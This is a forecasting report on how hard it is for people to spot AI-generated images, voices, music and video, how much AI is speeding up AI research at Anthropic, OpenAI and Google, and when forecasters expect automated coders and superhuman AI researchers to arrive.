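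Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result. In that web experiment, 165 users tried to tell real photographs from images made by the generator Midjourney and were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The choice of images probably explains much of the difference, because Pavão deliberately used difficult cases and carefully selected the AI images. Someone who generates a hundred fake photographs and publishes the most convincing one also benefits from such selection. Kim and Kim's figure is a better guide to how well people can identify AI images when nobody has selected the images for difficulty.

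Neither experiment covers the newest generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, as its example of the state of the art. Kim and Kim made their portraits four months earlier.

People can also get better at detecting AI-made media. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-made ones. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) suggests that members of an online forum who pool clues can do better than individuals working alone.

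By July 2026, the best AI models were better than young adults at telling which portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment were AI-made. Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. At those rates, if 1% of the portraits on a website were AI-made, only about 4% of the portraits Claude Fable 5 flagged would be fakes.

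### Voices

The largest test of AI voices is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In the game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on real recordings and clips from 138 speech generators. An earlier version in 2021 had 472 players and 13 generators.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI clips correctly called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings wrongly called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |

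Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their figures suggest that people have also become worse at telling the two apart. If listeners had only grown more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake and so caught more of the AI clips, but they caught slightly fewer. The comparison is rough because the two games used different recordings.

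Commercial generators, such as those of ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, were the hardest to recognise. Players called 61.3% of clips from these generators fake, but also 35.9% of real recordings, so their accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be about 63%. Players improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, probably because the game told them the answer each time, so people without that practice may do worse. Müller and Choong's detection software got 94.5% right. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) likewise concludes that synthetic speech can sometimes deceive listeners but that software can still detect it.

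In a study summarised in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time, and they mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. Cloning is therefore already good enough for some kinds of fraud. For example, a caller imitating a relative only has to be convincing for a few minutes, to someone who probably isn't listening for signs of AI.

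### Music

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 listeners in June and July 2025 for *Echoes of Humanity*. Most pairs combined a song by an independent artist with one that a member of the public had made with Suno, a commercial music generator. When listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time for similar-sounding pairs, and 75% for similar-sounding pairs with lyrics.

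The similar pairs are probably the better test of the technology, because listeners can compare the voices and production directly. If one song is heavy metal and the other is electronic, differences in style can hide the differences between AI and human work. All these rates exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-made, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell.

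The Suno songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, so songs from late 2026 would probably be harder to recognise as AI-made. Listeners with more than ten years' practice on an instrument did better than those with less than a year's.

Participants in one study also generally preferred AI music to human music. According to a later paper by Figueiredo and colleagues, Grötschla and colleagues generated songs to match the descriptions of songs by independent artists. But the researchers had curated the AI songs by hand, and independent artists are an easier standard to beat than the performers and producers behind current hits.

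In May 2026, an AI song displaced the singer Tyla from the top of Billboard's Afrobeats chart, according to *Dream machine* (2026). An unusual share of its plays came from automated streaming, so its position is weak evidence of how many people chose to listen to it. The essay argues that AI acts can chart and make money but that none has become a lasting star. Stardom depends on more than how a recording sounds, so the lack of lasting AI stars is better evidence about the market for AI performers than about the quality of their songs.

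### Short video

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues ran the largest of the recent video experiments, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). They asked 973 American adults to judge whether 18 silent clips of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. Half were real, and the rest came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. On average they predicted their own scores well but overestimated how they would rank against other people.

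In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) compared different ways of making a clip by showing 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds. Overall accuracy was 60%.

| Type of clip | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Veo 3, from a text description alone | 43% |
| Wan VACE, extending real footage beyond its original frame | 49% |
| LTX Video, animating a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |

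The 43% for Veo 3 is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because viewers were inclined to call any clip real. They called 57% of the Veo clips real, compared with 64% of the real clips, so they could still tell the two apart slightly, with an accuracy of about 53.5% on an equal mix. The study used only six Veo clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts, so the result shows what a skilled user could achieve in 2025 rather than what the generator typically produced.

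Both experiments removed the sound, although Sora 2 and Veo 3 can generate it. In a complete clip of someone talking, the voice, face and lip movements have to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that combinations of video, audio and text appear easier to recognise as AI-made than text or audio alone. The silent tests therefore probably overstate how often complete clips would pass for real.

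Video also has to obey physics. A generated glass of water can look good but empty without the water going anywhere, and a viewer may not notice in a short clip. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) tests this by giving Veo 3.1 the first frame and a description of a real physical scene. Viewers judge the real and generated versions of different scenes, and say what looked wrong in any clip they think is AI-made.

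Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025, scores video by calculation instead of relying on viewers. It gives a model the beginning of a filmed event, such as a collision, and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real footage. A score of 100 means the two differ no more than two real recordings of the same event. The best model at that time, which was given three seconds of footage, scored 29.5. OpenAI's original Sora was given only one frame and scored 10, although its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones. In April 2025, Sand AI reported a score of 56 for its model MAGI-1, which was also given real footage to continue. These scores are too old to describe the generators of late 2026, but the Sora result shows why realistic appearance and realistic physics need separate tests.

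### Feature films

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film directed by Zack London, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. Generative AI made every image in it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). People supplied the voices and music, according to the Serbian report *AI preuzima Holivud* (2026). Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that about 31 people worked on the film, which consists of short episodes set on a declining future Earth. Short episodes probably suit the technology, because fewer characters and places have to look the same throughout the film.

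A Chinese film, *Sanxingdui*, reached cinemas in October. Chen (2026) reports in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* that the film's makers spent more than two years on it, generated over 1.2 million preliminary images and went through more than 100 versions of the whole film. That is about 200 preliminary images for every second of the 100-minute film, so much of the work must have been in choosing what to keep and trying again.

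*Sanxingdui* cost a little over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), or about $15,000 a minute. A studio film of the same length with a $100 million budget costs $1 million a minute. AI can therefore make a feature film far more cheaply than a big studio can, even with a team of people in charge, though the result may not be as good. The film had 10,000 screenings on its opening day but sold few tickets, according to gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026). Poor sales may reflect the story, the marketing or a dislike of AI, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the images.

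### Does it matter who made it?

People judge the same work differently when they believe a machine made it. In a 2023 experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues showed participants AI-made pictures that were randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. Participants gave higher ratings to the pictures labelled as human-made.

Something similar may happen even without labels. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) collected ratings of 76 AI songs from listeners who didn't know who or what had composed them. Listeners tended to prefer the songs that sounded more human, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation can't show whether people enjoy music more when they think a person made it, or assume that a person made the songs they enjoy.

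Some people think the effect of labels is a prejudice and that blind tests are fairer. Others think audiences also value where a work came from. A news photograph is valuable because someone was there to take it, and a song about grief may mean more if the singer has lost somebody. There is a similar dispute in the film industry. Inquisitr reports that the Academy ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the Oscar for animated features, while its producer is presenting it to cinemas as animation.

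For forecasters, blind ratings are the better measure of what the technology can do. But an AI film could match professional work in a blind test and still fail in cinemas, so ratings with honest labels are better for predicting sales, at least where audiences will know that a work is AI-made.

### Can these results give a date?

None of these measurements supports a doubling time like those for software or hacking tasks. The voice experiments come closest, with listeners' accuracy at 72.8% in 2021 and about 63% for commercial voices in 2026. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would reach 50% in the early 2030s. But this projection rests on only two points, and it compares a general set of generators in 2021 with only the group that was hardest to detect in 2026. People's habits also changed between the two experiments, so the decline doesn't reflect the technology alone.

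Detection tests also saturate. Once accuracy has fallen to 50%, a better generator can't lower it further unless people judge AI work to be real more often than they do real work. The physics scores haven't saturated yet, but two results three months apart, from different developers, can't establish a rate of improvement.

Even if Elo ratings keep rising, they can't show when AI will match professionals unless the same ranking includes human work. Researchers could track the gap by adding the same kind of human work every year, such as 30-second advertisements made to a common brief, and recording how often viewers prefer it to the AI work when they don't know which is which.

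### Forecasts and outcomes

Surveys of AI researchers have included questions about several audiovisual milestones. The dates marked 2016 in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), who put each of these questions to about 40 researchers. The 2023 date comes from the later survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Milestone | Median forecast (year of survey) | Position in December 2026 |
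|---|---|---|
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | Mid-2025 (2016) | Probably late: ordinary listeners still do better than chance |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | Early 2027 (2016); 2028 or earlier (2023) | Open: the song tests above used little-known artists |
| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Autumn 2027 (2016) | Disputed: an AI song has topped a genre chart |
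| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a very different angle | About the start of 2028 (2016) | Open: tests of realism don't check whether the new view is correct |

The voice milestone is the only one whose date has passed. The best generator may have met it, since the 61.3% figure is an average over several commercial systems. But the milestone's standard is an expert listener, who should be harder to fool than the players of an online game. A voice actor also has to perform a part, which short clips hardly test.

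The Top 40 milestone is harder to judge. Topping a genre chart is easier than entering the overall chart, and automated streaming may have helped. But the question was whether a song is *good enough* to reach the Top 40, and such a song could still miss the chart because listeners or radio stations avoid AI music. In at least one study, participants preferred AI songs to those of independent artists, so this milestone is probably close.

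The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year. A milestone might therefore be met without anyone demonstrating it. For example, a company that could imitate a famous singer perfectly would have good legal reasons not to release the result. This makes the forecasts hard to prove wrong. A blind test with the artist's permission would be better evidence than the music charts of whether the milestone had been met.

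Public bets have clearer terms, though people can still disagree about the result. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. A generator had to get every detail right for at least three of five test descriptions, with ten attempts at each. One described a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim because he had judged the images too generously. He eventually won before the deadline with GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025.

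Alexander also wrote a question for the forecasting site Manifold about whether an AI will be able, in early 2028, to generate a full film from a prompt, at a quality roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. The two films of 2026 are long enough, but people directed them and chose what to keep, and in one case also provided the voices and music. To meet the standard, a system would have to do nearly all of this itself and keep its characters and story consistent across hundreds of clips, and developers have a little over a year left to build one.

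## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. That estimate comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The range of plausible figures is wide, and most of the best evidence is secret. Anthropic's staff think AI makes them about twelve times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because the rate at which models improve depends on more than how fast researchers work.

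### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Researchers choose which ideas to pursue, write code to test them, run experiments and analyse the results. Their company also has to supply computing power for the experiments and the final training run.

The change is easiest to see in coding. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that, by Anthropic's own figures from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools. On the hardest coding tasks, which have the vaguest instructions, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

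Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI: 40 for coding, 20 for running experiments, 10 for analysing results, 15 for choosing directions and 15 for waiting until computers are free. If AI makes the coding, experiments and analysis five times faster, those 70 days shrink to 14. The other 30 days don't change, so the project takes 44 days and the total gain is 100/44, or about 2.3 times. In general:

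total gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, the total gain is 1/(0.3 + 0.14), or about 2.3. Raising *s* from five to ten increases it only to 2.7, and even if the 70 days of work that AI speeds up took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Speeding up a larger share of the work makes a bigger difference than doubling *s*, since the total gain would be 3.1 if AI made 85% of the work five times faster.

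Choosing directions and waiting for computers originally took up 30% of the project and now take up 30 of the 44 days, or 68%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on the company's own research, describes the same pattern: the tasks hardest to automate take a growing share of researchers' effort, and computation may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

One episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August the company restricted where staff could run its Astra models, and within a week one type of training was using 59% less computing power on them. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

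The formula assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each activity. In practice, researchers do more of an activity when it takes less time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now test many more ideas. If the extra experiments are useful, research speeds up by more than the formula predicts.

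### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free tokens, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

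The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
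| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing those assumptions gives the wider range in the second row. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone don't show whether the acceleration is large or modest.

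They also can't fully separate a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be consistent with progress that jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but the company's relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later progress look faster by comparison.

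METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors.

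METR's overall judgement also draws on unpublished evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction affected them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

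Seeing the redacted material would not have settled every question. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it AI had caused.

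If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, with AI supplying 80% of the increase and other factors 20%, then without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. On this reading, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2).

That matches Anthropic's public risk report from August, which estimated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's "about twice" compares the present with the past.

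The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

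Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that it already has. This is uncertain, because METR's comparison period was not necessarily Anthropic's fastest. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

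Cotra also calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of progress to double. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, fourfold from more training computation and sixfold from better algorithms. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth, or 576-fold, into one year. If computation still grows only fourfold, the remaining 144-fold has to come from better algorithms. At the old rate of sixfold a year, that would take about 2.8 years, so researchers would have to work about 2.8 times as fast, close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times.

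Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays on its old path, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computation)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ten times the labour here means each researcher working ten times as fast at everything, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which METR considered very loose evidence.

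Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's computation for experiments probably grew faster than its earlier trend. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computation. Tripling algorithmic progress takes about seven times as much labour if only labour increases, but three times as much if computation for experiments also triples. In the second case, labour contributes a factor of 1.8 (3^0.55) and computation a factor of 1.6 (3^0.45).

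After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training computation doesn't answer the objection, because computing for experiments is separate from computing for training. But the dispute is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had enabled its researchers to use it, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

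### Measurements at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't give a success rate, so an agent could meet it while failing most long tasks.

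In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) reported how often agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers had given them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

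These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If success falls steadily with the logarithm of task length, as in METR's method, agents' 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. Both values are only approximate, because they lie near or below the bottom of the measured range, but they are far below METR's 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. One reason may be that OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody stepped in, and researchers may step in when the agent would have succeeded alone.

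Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. It is therefore hard to judge from the average success rate whether agents could complete a whole project. If a project included one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would finish both without help only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

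The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to keep work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate across all research tasks of that length would probably be lower.

This selection also affects the trend. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones. If three-quarters of its tasks are routine, it succeeds 50% of the time. If researchers come to trust it and half its tasks become open-ended, its success rate falls to 40%, although the agent has not changed. OpenAI says that its researchers have been delegating longer and more high-level tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved. Researchers have probably also become better at giving instructions, which would make the rise overstate the improvement.

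Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more cautious, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components with humans still involved. These two findings are consistent, because if AI made 30% of the work five times faster, the formula above gives a total speedup of only about 1.3 times. Google's conclusion doesn't contradict METR's either, since the two companies may use AI differently and Google may require a larger effect before calling it significant.

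### How the measurements can mislead

Researchers' reports of their own speed are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. Anthropic also used a staff survey for its February risk report, but in a May review METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

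People may mean different things by "faster". In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of tasks and the value of the work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour that would have taken twenty hours by hand. The researcher worked twenty times as fast, but if only two of the charts were worth making, the useful work would have taken just two hours by hand.

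Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

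Counts of activity don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they measure the amount of work done rather than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code a day as they had in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI-written code may be longer than necessary or need repairs later.

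Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise in code still means researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a formula like Tadepalli's, if coding has a weight of one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If half the new code is padding, output rises only to about 1.6 times its previous level (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6).

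OpenAI's counts have similar problems. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Popular AI's article *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. The count could fall as agents improve, since a better agent might finish a three-hour job in one hour.

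Spending has the same weakness, because it shows that OpenAI thinks agents are worth a lot of computing but not how much they contribute. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August. By November the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, partly because OpenAI had much more computing power than a year earlier.

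Measures of output come closest to what forecasters want to know. But a company's benchmark scores can rise because of extra computation, new staff or training aimed at the benchmarks, so forecasters have to work out how much of the rise comes from AI. Benchmarks also cover mainly well-specified tasks, which suit AI best. Counting discoveries avoids this limitation, and METR has examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But for AI research, public records would miss the improvements that companies keep secret.

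### What people still do

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the company's agents wrote between January and August. Most of the gains METR found at Anthropic also came from AI helping people, though staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

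Agents have taken over more of the routine support for researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix faulty experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Longer tasks still need supervision. Over roughly the first half of 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. More OpenAI researchers now run four or more agents at once, so the attention they can give each one may become a bottleneck too.

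## When could AI improve itself without human researchers?

Recent forecasts of when AI could take over AI research range from 2027 to the early 2030s. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The group sets two milestones along the route. An AI company reaches *Automated Coder* (AC) when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reaches *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

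Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company might reach either milestone and still keep its staff, because people and AI working together could do better than either alone. A SAR date is therefore a forecast of when AI research could continue without people.

### The feedback loop

If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement makes the next round of research faster. But the easy ideas run out, so each improvement also takes more work than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Software quality means the capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing.

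In the simplest version, AI does all the research, the supply of computing stays fixed, and research speed is proportional to software quality. A step is the time in which total research effort doubles. Each step needs twice as much effort as the last, but software quality doubles *r* times during each step, so the AI researchers work 2^*r* times as fast in the next one. Each step therefore takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before.

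| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step compared with the last | 15% longer | Same length | 13% shorter |
| Time for ten steps (first step = 1) | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Gain in software quality over ten steps | 256-fold | 1,024-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Time for endlessly many steps | No limit | No limit | 7.7 |

With *r* at 1.2, the steps shrink so fast that their total length is finite, at about 7.7 times the length of the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ...). If the first step took three months, all the others would fit into the following 20 months. Infinite progress is impossible, so *r* would eventually have to fall, but software could improve thousands of times over before it did. With *r* at 0.8, progress continues but slows unless the company adds computing power.

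Some published estimates of *r* are above 1 and others are below it. *AI 2027* makes a crude estimate of *r* from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to SAR. In its model, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which would require an *r* of about 2.1 in the simple version above.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published eight months later, is much less explosive. In its median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only the AI's research judgement improves, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. But the doublings sped up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.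 Tom Davidson and Houlden approach the same question mainly through trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts with coding and needs a threshold for the effective compute at which an AI reaches AC. The forecasters have used three kinds of evidence, or anchors, to set it.

The first anchor was METR's time horizon. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend to that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder forward by about six months. He had earlier wondered whether a horizon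 of one month might be enough or whether a hundred years might be necessary. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at the same pace.

The forecast also depends on whether growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters expect this because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time instead, his December 2025 forecast for AC moved five years later, to 2034.

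In August 2026, the forecasters added coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track how fast uplift minus 1 grows:

months until AC = *D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1))

*D* is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, *U*_now is the current uplift, and *U*_AC is the uplift at which AC arrives. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's median estimates as 2 for *U*_now, five months for *D* and 20 for *U*_AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

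Raising the threshold to 32 delays AC by only about four months. The current uplift matters more, since Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04, from a METR experiment, would delay AC until spring 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain because it relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. By their reports, uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further in deference to colleagues who think the pace is slower.

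The third anchor is revenue. According to Lifland and colleagues, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters therefore guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and infer a capability level from that figure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing a company reserves for customers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight.

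Once the threshold is set, the model simulates how fast effective compute grows towards it. Effective compute grows through more training computation and better software, and software progress depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments and research judgement. As AI automates more of the coding, the project can run experiments faster. This benefit shrinks over time because computing power increasingly limits how many experiments the project can run.

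Research judgement, which the forecasters call "research taste", then becomes more important. It covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. An AI that rose from the median to the top would give a company about four times as much value from each experiment, without any new chips. SAR arrives when AI has automated coding and matches the best human researcher's judgement.

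From then on, the feedback loop runs without human labour. Depending on the assumptions, it either produces AI far better than the best humans within months or stalls until the company gets more computing power. In August the forecasters also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

### How the forecasts changed

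The forecasters adjust the model's results by judgement, and their dates moved earlier throughout 2026.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's AC median | Eli Lifland's AC median | Brendan Halstead's AC median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change mainly to the faster trend in METR's time horizons. The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

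The November update shortened the timelines much further. All the forecasters now expect SAR, the harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

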